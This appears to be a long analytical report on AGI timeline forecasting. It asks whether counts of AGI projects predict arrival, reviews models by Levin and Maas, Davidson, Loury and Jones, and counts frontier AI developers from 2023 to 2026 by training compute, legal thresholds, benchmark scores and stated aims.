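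The history of the atomic bomb does not show that the number of projects generally falls as a goal comes closer. It is one case, and an obvious choice only because everyone knows how it ended. The Human Genome Project suggests a different pattern, since it gained a private competitor, Celera, in 1998, a few years before it finished. A writer who picked that example could argue that new entrants are a sign that success is near. The expert-systems boom is also a selected case, because people remember it mainly for its collapse.

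### How to recognise a runway

Levin and Maas use the atomic bomb to ask how anyone could tell that AGI had come within reach of a single huge engineering programme. They call this situation a "runway", meaning that the main theoretical breakthroughs have happened and the remaining problems are well enough defined for a massively funded project to solve them within several years. Nuclear weapons reached that point by 1942. In 1932, they argue, the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody yet knew that building one would involve separating isotopes or designing explosive lenses, so nobody could have known what to spend the money on.

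Levin and Maas use the term "surface area" for how easily many people can work on a problem at once. When the surface area is small, progress depends on a sequence of difficult ideas, and hiring more researchers does little to speed it up. A large surface area allows a government to speed up progress by spending more. On this view, concentrated investment matters much more once the runway has begun than it does before.

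They propose six kinds of evidence that AGI has reached a runway:

- researchers can list the sub-problems that would together produce AGI if solved
- they can estimate how performance improves with computing power, data and other inputs
- progress depends more on capital than on scarce scientific insight
- there are several approaches to each likely bottleneck, which teams can try in parallel
- experiments give results quickly
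- well-informed companies and governments change their behaviour, for example by seeking far more money or becoming more secretive.

The list does not include the number of projects. The closest item on it is parallel approaches, but one laboratory can pursue five approaches, and 20 companies can all pursue the same one.

A rise in the number of very large projects could instead follow from the runway. Governments have little reason to start a crash programme while they believe that no amount of money would get them to AGI soon. Once they believe that money would be enough, each may start at once for fear that rivals, reasoning the same way, will get there first. The number of national crash programmes could then go suddenly from zero to several. This would be a late warning, and possibly a false one, because governments can misjudge whether money would be enough. Levin and Maas think that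 the Strategic Computing Initiative was such a misjudgement. They add that runway sprints would deserve attention even if nine out of ten were premature. At that ratio, which is only an illustration, nine out of ten crash programme launches would be false alarms.

In 2020 they thought AGI had most likely not reached the runway, because hardly any leading laboratory claimed to have a full plan for building it and there were no credible rumours of a secret government project. Another reason was that no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies with research budgets above $10 billion each could have paid for much more. However, they allowed that simply enlarging systems like GPT-3 might be enough, in which case the runway had already begun without most people noticing.

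Levin and Maas's argument about money no longer holds. They considered a project effectively beyond the private sector if it matched the peak spending of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, about 0.4% of American GDP, or some $80 billion a year in 2020. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest $725 billion between them in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. American GDP is now a little over $30 trillion, so 0.4% is about $125 billion. The four companies would together exceed that even if only a fifth of their investment went towards AGI.

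Levin and Maas said that a sudden, vast increase in a laboratory's funding would probably mean that it had found productive uses for the money. By that standard, AI companies' spending in 2026 is evidence for a runway. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because data centres that serve existing AI products and ordinary cloud computing would be worth building even if AGI were decades away, whereas the Manhattan Project's factories had no purpose without the bomb. Many investors can also be wrong at the same time, as they were in the 1980s. The spending therefore removes one of the main reasons for thinking in 2020 that the runway was still ahead, but it doesn't establish that the companies are on it.

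The investment in 2026 comes from four competing companies, so someone watching only for new national programmes would have missed it. Levin and Maas had instead pictured a government crash programme, perhaps working through private companies, and some people now propose a single AGI project.

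## Forecasts built on the amount of research effort

The history of earlier technologies shows that the number of developers can rise or fall while progress continues, but not whether more projects would, other things being equal, bring AGI sooner. Simple models suggest that this depends on what is holding the field back. More projects should help if researchers lack an idea, but can cause a delay if they lack a large enough computer.

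### Many projects looking for one idea

Suppose that n projects are looking for the same missing piece, and that each has a small probability h of finding it in any given year, whatever the others do. This h is a hazard rate, the probability per year that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazards of independent projects add up, so

expected wait = 1 / (nh).

If each project's hazard, h, is 0.5% a year, ten projects have a combined hazard of 5% a year and an expected wait of 20 years. In this model, doubling the number of projects to twenty halves the expected wait to ten years. But the actual change between 2017 and 2020, from 70 projects to 72, would shorten a 20-year wait by less than seven months.

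The formula treats all projects as equally likely to succeed. If a project's hazard is instead proportional to its staff, the wait depends on the total workforce, however many projects it is divided among. Under the staff sizes assumed earlier for the 2020 survey, the 30 small projects make up 42% of the list but only 7% of the workforce. If all 30 closed, a 20-year wait would lengthen to about 21 and a half years, compared with 34 years under a forecast based on the number of projects.

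The least plausible assumption is that projects succeed or fail independently, because they copy one another's methods. Suppose a particular approach has a 50% chance of being able to produce AGI and, if it can, each project using it has a 1% chance of succeeding each year. Ten projects that all use this approach have about a 32% chance of producing AGI within ten years. Twenty have a 43% chance, and adding more can't raise the chance above 50%. If the 20 projects are split evenly between two such approaches, whose chances of working are independent, the chance is 53%. The number of different approaches therefore matters as well as the number of projects.

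In a 1961 paper on research and development, the economist Richard Nelson argued for pursuing several designs in parallel while the early work is cheap and nobody can tell which is best, then choosing among them before the expensive stage begins. If a whole field behaved this way, the number of approaches would fall as the goal came closer.

Glenn Loury added competition in 1979. In his model, each firm chooses how much to invest, and a larger investment gives it a higher hazard rate. When another rival enters, each firm has less chance of winning and invests less. The combined hazard rate still rises, though by less than if every firm kept investing as before, so the first success comes sooner on average. Loury also found that free entry attracts more firms than is best for society, because each firm ignores that part of its chance of winning comes at its rivals' expense.

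### Duplicated work and harder problems

Economists who study growth usually model the number of researchers instead of the number of firms. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, uses a model by the economist Charles Jones. With a parameter for duplicated work, which Davidson's simpler version omits, it is

yearly improvement in technology = δ × L^λ × A^φ,

where L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant.

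The exponent λ allows for what Jones calls "stepping on toes", when researchers duplicate one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress made in a year if λ is 1, but increases it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. In the parallel search above, going from ten projects to 20 would cut the expected wait from 20 years to ten if λ is 1, but only to about 14 if λ is 0.5.

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new research. It is positive if earlier discoveries make researchers more productive and negative if they make new ideas harder to find. Davidson cites evidence from Nicholas Bloom and co-authors that the number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while the growth rate of technology stayed roughly constant. The effective number of researchers in the United States, for example, grew by an average of 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. Jones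 concluded from this pattern that φ is below 1, since otherwise the growing number of researchers would have caused the growth rate of technology to rise.

When λ is 1, the long-run growth rate of technology in this model is the growth rate of L divided by (1 − φ). If φ is −1, a workforce that grows by 4.3% a year sustains technological growth of only about 2.2% a year, and if the workforce stops growing, technological growth gradually falls to zero. A field may therefore need more researchers every year just to keep up its pace, so a growing field doesn't necessarily mean that progress is accelerating.

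### Dividing a fixed stock of computers

Now suppose that researchers already have the ideas, and that AGI requires one very large training run. If every AI chip in the world belonged to one project, the largest possible run would grow by a factor of g each year. If n projects divide the same chips equally, each can do a run only 1/n as large. They have to wait until growth makes up the difference, so

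delay in years = ln n / ln g.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, cite tracking by the research institute Epoch AI that puts the growth of training compute for leading models at four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold growth, dividing the chips among five projects costs exactly one year. The delay would be longer if growth slowed:

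| Equal projects | Fivefold growth | Fourfold growth | Twofold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 years | 0.5 years | 1.0 years |
| 5 | 1.0 years | 1.2 years | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 1.9 years | 2.2 years | 4.3 years |

When projects differ in size, the delay depends only on the largest project's share of the chips. If one company holds 40%, the delay at fivefold growth is about seven months, whether two rivals or 200 hold the rest. Start-ups that together hold 1% of the chips would hardly change the date, however many there are.

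The calculation also assumes that the stock of chips doesn't depend on the number of projects, which is doubtful because rival companies may spend more than a single company would. If competition among five equal projects doubled the total stock, the one-year delay would shrink to about seven months, and if it multiplied the stock by five, there would be no delay.

AGI may need both a new idea and a large training run, in which case it arrives only once both are available. More projects then bring AGI closer if the idea is the bottleneck and delay it if computing power is. If the bottleneck changed from the idea to computing power between 2020 and 2026, a rise in the number of projects in 2020 could be good evidence that AGI will arrive earlier, and the same rise in 2026 could be good evidence that it will arrive later.

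### Counting years of work as failed attempts

The parallel-search formula is of little use without a value for h, the probability that a given project will build AGI this year, and nobody knows that value. Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate something similar from the history of the field. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and received only yearly reports on the inputs to AI research and on whether anyone had built AGI. He asked what such a person should believe in 2021. Under his demanding definition, AGI is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

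He starts from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He treats each year of AI research as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and initially regards every value of that chance as equally likely. After n failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). The 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020 give a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

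Davidson rejects this answer because of what it implies about 1956. A person following Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. He therefore uses a more general rule:

probability that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the probability of success one would have assigned to the first trial, n is the number of failures so far, and v sets how quickly failures lower the estimated probability. Davidson calls v the number of "virtual successes", because it works like successes observed before the trials began, and he prefers values between 0.5 and 1. If N is 100 and v is 1, a hundred failures reduce the chance per trial from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. If v is 0.1, they reduce it to 1 in 1,100, which he finds much too large a change.

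The choice of N matters most. After considering comparable cases, Davidson settles on a range from 100 to 1,000 for a trial of one year, with 300 as his central value. For one comparison, he lists 11 ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build, with a median completion time of 75 years. He considers all these arguments fairly weak and says one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. With N at 300, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance by 2036 is about 4%.

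He then repeats the exercise with other kinds of trial, such as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, or a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute yet used to develop an AI system. He uses percentages because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort needed, and because in Jones's model with φ below 1, each 1% increase in total research improves technology by about the same percentage.

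To find N for researcher-years, Davidson assumes that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, the American average above. If AI research had grown at that rate, the forecast would match the one for calendar years. His sources imply that AI research grew by between 3% and 21% a year, but none directly reports the average growth in the number of researchers. He relies mainly on a figure of 11.4% for growth in peer-reviewed papers. At 11%, trials occur about two and a half times as fast as at 4.3%, which raises the central forecast for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

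To account for compute, he has to convert between research and hardware. Over seven years, better algorithms had reduced the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. The total number of researcher-years had roughly doubled over the same period, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute. He also makes some speculative comparisons with the computation in human brains and in evolution, which raise his central estimate.

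| Kind of trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The table gives Davidson's probabilities of AGI by 2036. After weighting the different kinds of trial and allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible, he estimates a probability of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

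Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the framework as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, repeated attempts that either succeed or fail. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial", so its probability means nothing. The objection has some force, since researchers in 1956 did not make separate, successive attempts at AGI. Davidson's defence is that the trials are only a way to construct a probability distribution over the total effort needed, and that one can judge this distribution directly. He chooses N so that using monthly instead of yearly trials makes no material difference. That seems to me an adequate answer to the objection, but N still depends on a rough judgement about how hard AGI looked in advance.

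### How the 2021 forecast has aged

Davidson considered a conservative assumption that the largest training run by 2036 would cost $100 million and an aggressive one that it would cost $100 billion. GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. Sarma and colleagues estimated that leading training runs in early 2026 cost between $100 million and $1 billion, so spending reached Davidson's conservative figure about ten years early.

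Together with his forecast of cheaper chips, the conservative assumption implied that the largest training run in 2036 would use about 2,200 times as much compute as GPT-3. If compute grew four- to fivefold a year, developers would reach that level in about five years, so the compute trials he expected over 16 years have probably already taken place. Using his central settings without the biological comparisons, his rule gave those trials about a 7% chance of producing AGI.

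If those trials have failed, the chance of success per trial is now slightly lower, but trials are coming faster than Davidson expected. Applying the same settings from 2026 onward, and assuming that compute keeps growing fourfold to fivefold a year, gives roughly an 11% to 13% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson did not make this update himself, and such fast growth may be hard to pay for over another ten years.

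Other forecasters are far more confident of an early date. On Metaculus, a platform that combines the predictions of many forecasters, the median for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, although the platform's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. Much of the difference arises because Davidson's imaginary recluse never sees what AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson thought that this omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but by 2026 it more likely makes them too low.

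Sarma and colleagues say Davidson's central estimates range from mid-century to as early as the 2030s. That doesn't match his report, where a 20% chance by 2100 puts the median well after 2100, and even the highest figure in the table above is only 28% by 2036. Language models drafted most of their text, and the human authors seem to have missed this error when they checked it.

### Why growth matters more than the level

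Davidson's rule has a surprising consequence for project counts. The following derivation is not in his report. It counts each researcher-year as one trial, which is the simplest option and one he considered but did not prefer.

Let L be the number of researchers this year and R the total number of researcher-years so far, all of them unsuccessful. With v equal to 1, each new researcher-year has a probability of 1/(N + R) of producing AGI, so

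yearly hazard ≈ L / (N + R).

If the number of researchers has long grown at a steady exponential rate g, the accumulated total R is about L/g. Substituting gR for L gives

yearly hazard ≈ g × R / (N + R).

Once R is much larger than N, the fraction is close to 1, so the yearly hazard is close to g and barely depends on the number of researchers.

If N is 10,000 researcher-years and growth is 11% a year, a field with 100,000 researcher-years behind it has a yearly hazard of 10.0%, and a field with a million has a hazard of 10.9%. Ten times as much effort makes almost no difference because the larger field has also gone through ten times as much effort without success. Doubling the growth rate to 22% would double the larger field's hazard.

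The parallel-search formula gave the opposite answer, that doubling the number of projects doubles the hazard, because it treats h as known. In Davidson's approach h is unknown, and a long history of failure by many researchers is a reason to think it is low. The hazard is higher when current effort is large compared with all past effort.

A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that introduced Davidson's work, reached a similar result in a different way. The reader argued that people who think about AI timing should expect to live near the end of the period before AGI, since that is when most such people live. If their number grows exponentially, the median such person lives one doubling before AGI arrives. A yearly hazard of g gives the same answer, because its median wait is ln 2 / g, the time the field takes to double. Unlike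 the derivation from failed trials, the reader's argument depends on treating oneself as a random member of the group, which is contentious.

The derivation applies to a count of projects only if the average size and quality of projects stay constant, so that the count grows at the same rate as effort. Growth must also have been steady for a long time, past effort must be large compared with N, and every researcher-year must have the same unknown chance of success. If v is 0.5 instead of 1, the hazard approaches half the growth rate.

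The project surveys show how much errors in counting projects can distort these forecasts. The uncorrected rise from 45 projects to 72 implies growth of about 16% a year and a median wait for AGI of a little over four years. The corrected rise from 70 to 72 implies growth of about 0.9% a year and a median wait of 74 years. Neither figure is a sensible forecast, because three years of data cannot establish a long exponential trend. But the difference between them comes entirely from the search method, and it is far larger than most disagreements between experts.

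With Davidson's preferred trials, the 1% increases, a field that grows steadily by 11% a year goes through about ten and a half trials every year, whether it has 1,000 researchers or 100,000, so the number of researchers again doesn't affect the hazard. But the yearly hazard slowly declines instead of settling at the growth rate, and after a very long time it approaches 1 divided by the number of years since the field began.

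A sudden jump in the number of researchers still has some effect. If their number had doubled overnight in 2020 and then kept growing by 11% a year, the probability of AGI by 2036 would rise from 8% to about 10.5% under Davidson's central settings for researcher-years. Doubling the number of projects would raise the probability less if the new projects were small, as most of those in the surveys were.

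### What forecasters measure instead

Few of the well-known forecasting methods seem to use a count of projects. In 2018, when Baum's survey was new, Everitt and colleagues listed signs of when AGI might arrive. Besides the trends in algorithms and computing costs mentioned earlier, they noted that the computing power available for AI had recently been doubling every three to four months. They also mentioned a new course on AGI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a sign that the idea was becoming mainstream. They cited Baum's survey in their introduction as a guide to the projects' attitudes to ethics and safety, but did not use it in their discussion of dates.

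Another sign on their list was the development of systems that can handle concepts and language. They cited David Jilk's argument that an AGI would need this ability to use human knowledge, so systems that had it would indicate that AGI was near. Language models now have much of this ability. Whether the indicator worked depends on how long AGI takes to follow, but it at least concerned what the systems could do.

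The models that Sarma and colleagues review mostly start from compute. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, also for Open Philanthropy, compares the compute that developers can afford with estimates of the computation in human brains and in evolution. Its median forecast was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022. A model from Epoch AI combines growth in investment, cheaper hardware and better algorithms with an upper limit on the compute required, and gave a median of about 2033 in March 2026. In a separate model from 2023, Davidson added the possibility that AI systems take over part of the research. The review does not list the number of competing laboratories as an input to any of these models.

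Expert surveys and forecasting platforms are different, because participants can use whatever evidence they like. Some may well have been influenced by the number of new companies. The median forecast on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets often shifted quickly after major model releases, which suggests that forecasters were responding mainly to what the models could do, though new companies and new models often appear together.

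Sarma and colleagues also rate the signals. They consider trends in compute, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier forecasts highly robust, by which they mean consistent and independent, not accurate for any particular date. They give a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more compute and data) and a low rating to predictions of specific years. They suggest monitoring reasoning ability, the automation of AI research, economic effects, spending on compute and capabilities relevant to national security. Their list does not include the number of projects or laboratories. They say that their review is not systematic, so they could have missed a forecaster who relies on such a count.

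Investment shares a weakness with the number of projects. The companies that spend the most are often the ones that predict AGI soonest, so their spending is not independent support for their predictions. Sarma and colleagues add that a company may invest because it fears falling behind a rival, even if it has not concluded that AGI is close. Total investment does, however, reflect the size of projects, which a simple count does not.

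A count of AGI projects could improve one part of a compute-based forecast. To predict the largest training run from the world's total supply of chips, a forecaster has to estimate how the leading companies will divide them. That estimate depends on the number of leading companies and, above all, on the biggest company's share. The count is less useful to a forecaster who extrapolates from the largest past training runs, since those runs already reflect how the chips were divided.

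## How many developers are at the frontier, 2023 to 2026

The number of developers at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 ranged from two to a dozen or more, depending on the definition. The table compares definitions based on training compute, closeness to the best model, stated aims and the law. Most rows use lists of models from Epoch AI, but the developer totals are new to this report.

| Definition | Date | Developers | Names |
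|---|---|---|---|
| Trained a model with over 10^25 FLOP | June 2025 | 12 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, NVIDIA, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei, Aramco |
| Within 10 points of the best model on Epoch's Capabilities Index | June 2025 | 6 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| The same | 1 September 2026 | 8 | the six above, Moonshot, Meta |
| States an aim of building AGI or superintelligence | 2026 | at least 12 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic (as "powerful AI"), Meta, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Reflection AI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax |
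| Legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP (European Union) | June 2025 | up to 12 | as in the first row, if they offer the model in the EU |
| Legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP (United States) | June 2025 | 2 | xAI, probably Anthropic |

The first two rows describe the same month, but only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI appear in both. DeepSeek and Alibaba had models close to the best, but none on the list of the largest training runs. Inflection and Aramco had trained very large models that were nowhere near the best.

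### Counting by training compute

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP in training. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 such models from 12 developers. Only OpenAI, Google and Inflection had trained one by the end of 2023. Eight more developers did so in 2024, and one more in 2025.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models. Weighting the 12 developers by their number of models gives an effective number of 7.3. Doubling the threshold to 2 × 10^25 FLOP leaves eight developers, and raising it to 5 × 10^25 leaves five.

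Epoch had to estimate most of these figures because developers rarely publish them. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. It inferred some language models' compute from their test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. It also left out 22 models that may have crossed the threshold. It searched exhaustively for models from seven companies known to have enough hardware, but only briefly for models from many others, so it was more likely to miss obscure developers, as were the project surveys.

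More developers pass a fixed threshold every year because the frontier moves away from it. When GPT-4 came out, 10^25 FLOP was about half the compute of the largest training run. By February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, it was about 2%. Hardware had become cheaper and budgets had grown, so many companies could afford a run that once needed one of the richest laboratories in the world. This process has gone further at the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, two models had passed it in 2017, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024. Such totals are also cumulative, so Inflection remains on the list of 12 although Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024.

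Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would cross various thresholds by 2028. They projected the total compute for AI, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts were:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
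| Total over 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Total over 10^26 FLOP by the end of the year | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The 90% forecast intervals for 2028 are wide, at 103 to 306 models over 10^25 FLOP and 7 to 35 models within a factor of ten of the largest.

The rows are not directly comparable because the first two are running totals and the third counts only new models. Subtracting each year's total over 10^25 FLOP from the next year's gives 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028. The count above the fixed threshold therefore still rises, though the contrast is smaller than 165 against 15.

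The flat third row looks like a prediction that the frontier will stay about as crowded as it is, but it follows almost entirely from an assumption. Kumar and Manning put about 90% of each year's training compute into models within a factor of ten of the largest, and their middle assumption is that the largest run takes about 16% of the total. If the sizes of those models are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, their average is 39% of the largest, so

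number of models near the largest ≈ 0.90 / (0.16 × 0.39) ≈ 14.

The forecast stays flat because the assumed share of the largest run stays the same from 2025 to 2028, and the growth of compute isn't part of the calculation. The typical share chosen for those years is lower than the historical record alone suggested, because more developers were expected to train at the largest scale. The paper cites xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers, but only xAI was still close to the best models in 2026.

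The method was also checked against 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its 90% interval. This is limited support, because the method had been fitted to data that include those years.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of about 30 models over 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. The count above a fixed threshold rises mechanically, however, and the two forecasts differ more on the number of models near the frontier, which would indicate how many developers can keep up. Epoch expects the number of models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute to grow by 11% a year and reach only 11 in 2030. It calls the historical trend weak, and its alternative scenarios for 2030 range from three such models to 56.

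### Counting by law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The first row of the main table is therefore a rough upper limit on the number of developers the Act would have covered in mid-2025. Some may not offer their models in Europe, and Kumar and Manning note that video generators may not count as general-purpose AI. The count could also be too low, because the duties may extend to companies that modify someone else's model.

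The Biden administration used a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP in its AI Diffusion Framework, export rules that the Trump administration withdrew in May 2025. California adopted the same threshold that September in a law, SB 53, which defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model above it. A large frontier developer must also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. On Epoch's June 2025 list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates over 10^26 FLOP, and the Opus 4 estimate was speculative.

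Legislators can cut the number of regulated developers by raising the threshold. Both the European and American frameworks let officials adjust it, so changes in the legal count over time may reflect decisions about administrative burden as much as changes in the industry. California's revenue test can also leave developers out of the count, because a well-funded laboratory with no product could train an enormous model and still not be a "large frontier developer" under the state's law.

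### Counting by closeness to the best model

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, on an arbitrary scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of five points went with about a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. By that estimate, a developer ten points behind would have a model that handles tasks about a quarter as long.

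In the copy of the index that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5. The best model from each of the other leading developers scored as follows:

| Developer | Best score | Points behind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot | 157.3 | 5.2 |
| Google | 157.1 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | 156.4 | 6.1 |
| xAI | 156.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| Meta | 155.2 | 7.3 |
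| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 152.0 | 10.5 |
| Thinking Machines | 150.2 | 12.3 |
| MiniMax | 147.8 | 14.7 |
| NVIDIA | 143.1 | 19.4 |
| Mistral | 142.5 | 20.0 |

A cut-off of five points gives two developers, ten points gives eight, 15 gives 11 and 20 gives 13. Most of the increase comes between five and eight points, where the count rises from two to eight. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 alone runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so an exact count at any cut-off between five and eight points would be false precision.

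A count based on distance from the leader also changes when only the leader's score changes. If one company had released a model five points better than Fable 5 that day, the number of developers within ten points would have dropped from eight to two. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later, and in November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within about ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Adding those models would require recounting everything from a newer copy of the index, because Epoch re-estimates old scores as results come in. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1 in the September copy and 154.0 in another Epoch AI analysis, and a shift of that size could put Zhipu within ten points of the leader.

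The index is also incomplete, with no models from ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu or Xiaomi in the September data. Epoch requires results on at least four benchmarks, so a developer may be missing because its models weren't tested on enough of them. The count of eight developers within ten points therefore includes only tested developers, and the true number may be higher.

### The new laboratories and what they say they want

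Counting developers by stated aim has the same problem with labels as the 2017 and 2020 surveys. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said he dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", so a strict keyword search could leave out the company with the best model on the September index. The 12 names in the table are a minimum, and a wide search like the one in 2020 would probably find many more small projects.

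Several of the 12 developers are new, and former staff of larger laboratories started some of them. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Three months later, it had about ten employees and had raised $1 billion. Reflection AI, which two former DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, raised $2 billion in October 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that Reflection AI has roughly 320 staff, but could identify only a small number of them as senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

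Thinking Machines Lab shows how little the tests have in common. Former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati launched it in February 2025, and it raised $2 billion that July. It is not among the 12 because it does not present itself mainly as an AGI project, but it has a model about 12 points behind the best on the index. Safe Superintelligence is named for its goal but has no model on the index.

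When 20 researchers leave a large company to start their own, the total workforce stays the same, so under the earlier models the date of AGI should hardly change. The split can still matter if the founders pursue an approach their old employer had neglected, or if they attract money that would not otherwise have gone to AI. It can also slow both groups down by dividing a team that worked well together. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the new laboratory is doing, which is hard to find out before it has a product.

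Among the Chinese developers, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, in 2023, and Moonshot began as a start-up the same year. Both say they aim to build AGI. The 2020 survey found no AGI project at Alibaba, but in February 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, named AGI as the company's main goal in AI. Alibaba had been releasing language models since 2023, so a count based on stated aims would have included it about two years later than a count of serious developers.

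### Starting from someone else's model

Some developers publish a model's weights (its learned parameters), so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and train it further. This post-training usually takes far less compute than the original run but can improve a model a lot. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and followed it less than a month later with R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3 on the September copy of Epoch AI's index, about half a year of progress at the recent rate. DeepSeek did this work itself, but another group could have tried because V3's weights were public.

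Similarly, Stability AI made Stable Beluga 2 in 2023 by giving Meta's Llama 2-70B extra training. At the end of that year, Stable Beluga 2 was 9.4 points behind GPT-4, while the original Llama 2 was 12.6 points behind. A ten-point rule therefore counts Stability AI as a frontier developer and excludes Meta, even though Meta had done the expensive part of the training.

By September 2026, a group could download Moonshot's Kimi K3 and, without changing it, have a model within six points of the best. The number of frontier developers would mean almost nothing if it included every group that did this, but leaving out everyone who starts from a published model would miss any group that greatly improved one. Epoch's compute lists avoid the problem by treating a post-trained model and its base as one model, but this also hides such improvements.

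Open weights also weaken the argument that falling behind in compute forces a company out of the field, because a small group can return whenever someone publishes a strong model by building on it. Such a group's position is less secure than its score suggests, since it depends on other developers continuing to publish. Epoch AI adds that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would make the models look closer to the frontier than they are.

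### How the largest developers share compute, money and staff

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably had just over 1 million. Its later estimate for Google DeepMind is between 1 million and 2.5 million. Meta and xAI are the other two of the five American developers with the most compute, and xAI was probably fifth. These estimates do not yet include the leading Chinese laboratories.

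If Anthropic had 1.1 million and Meta and xAI each had between 0.5 and 1 million, the effective number of developers among the five would be between 3.7 and 4.8. So the compute was spread quite evenly, and no company was nearly as dominant as the Manhattan Project was in 1944. The largest of the five would have held between 26% and 40% of their combined total. If the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, the earlier formula implies that dividing the chips among five companies delays the largest run by about seven to ten months compared with putting them all into one run. In practice, this is an upper range, because each company also needs chips to serve its users and run experiments.

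Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from such companies. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Yet three of the eight developers within ten points of the best model in September 2026 were Chinese, so a country's share of chips was a poor guide to its number of competitive developers. The Chinese developers may have compensated with efficient methods, rented chips abroad or learned from other developers' models, and the index may overstate the abilities of some of their models.

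Spending at the top is also becoming more even. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2026 compute budget at about $50 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The newer laboratories operate on a much smaller scale. The $2 billion that Reflection AI raised in 2025 would cover about two weeks of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget.

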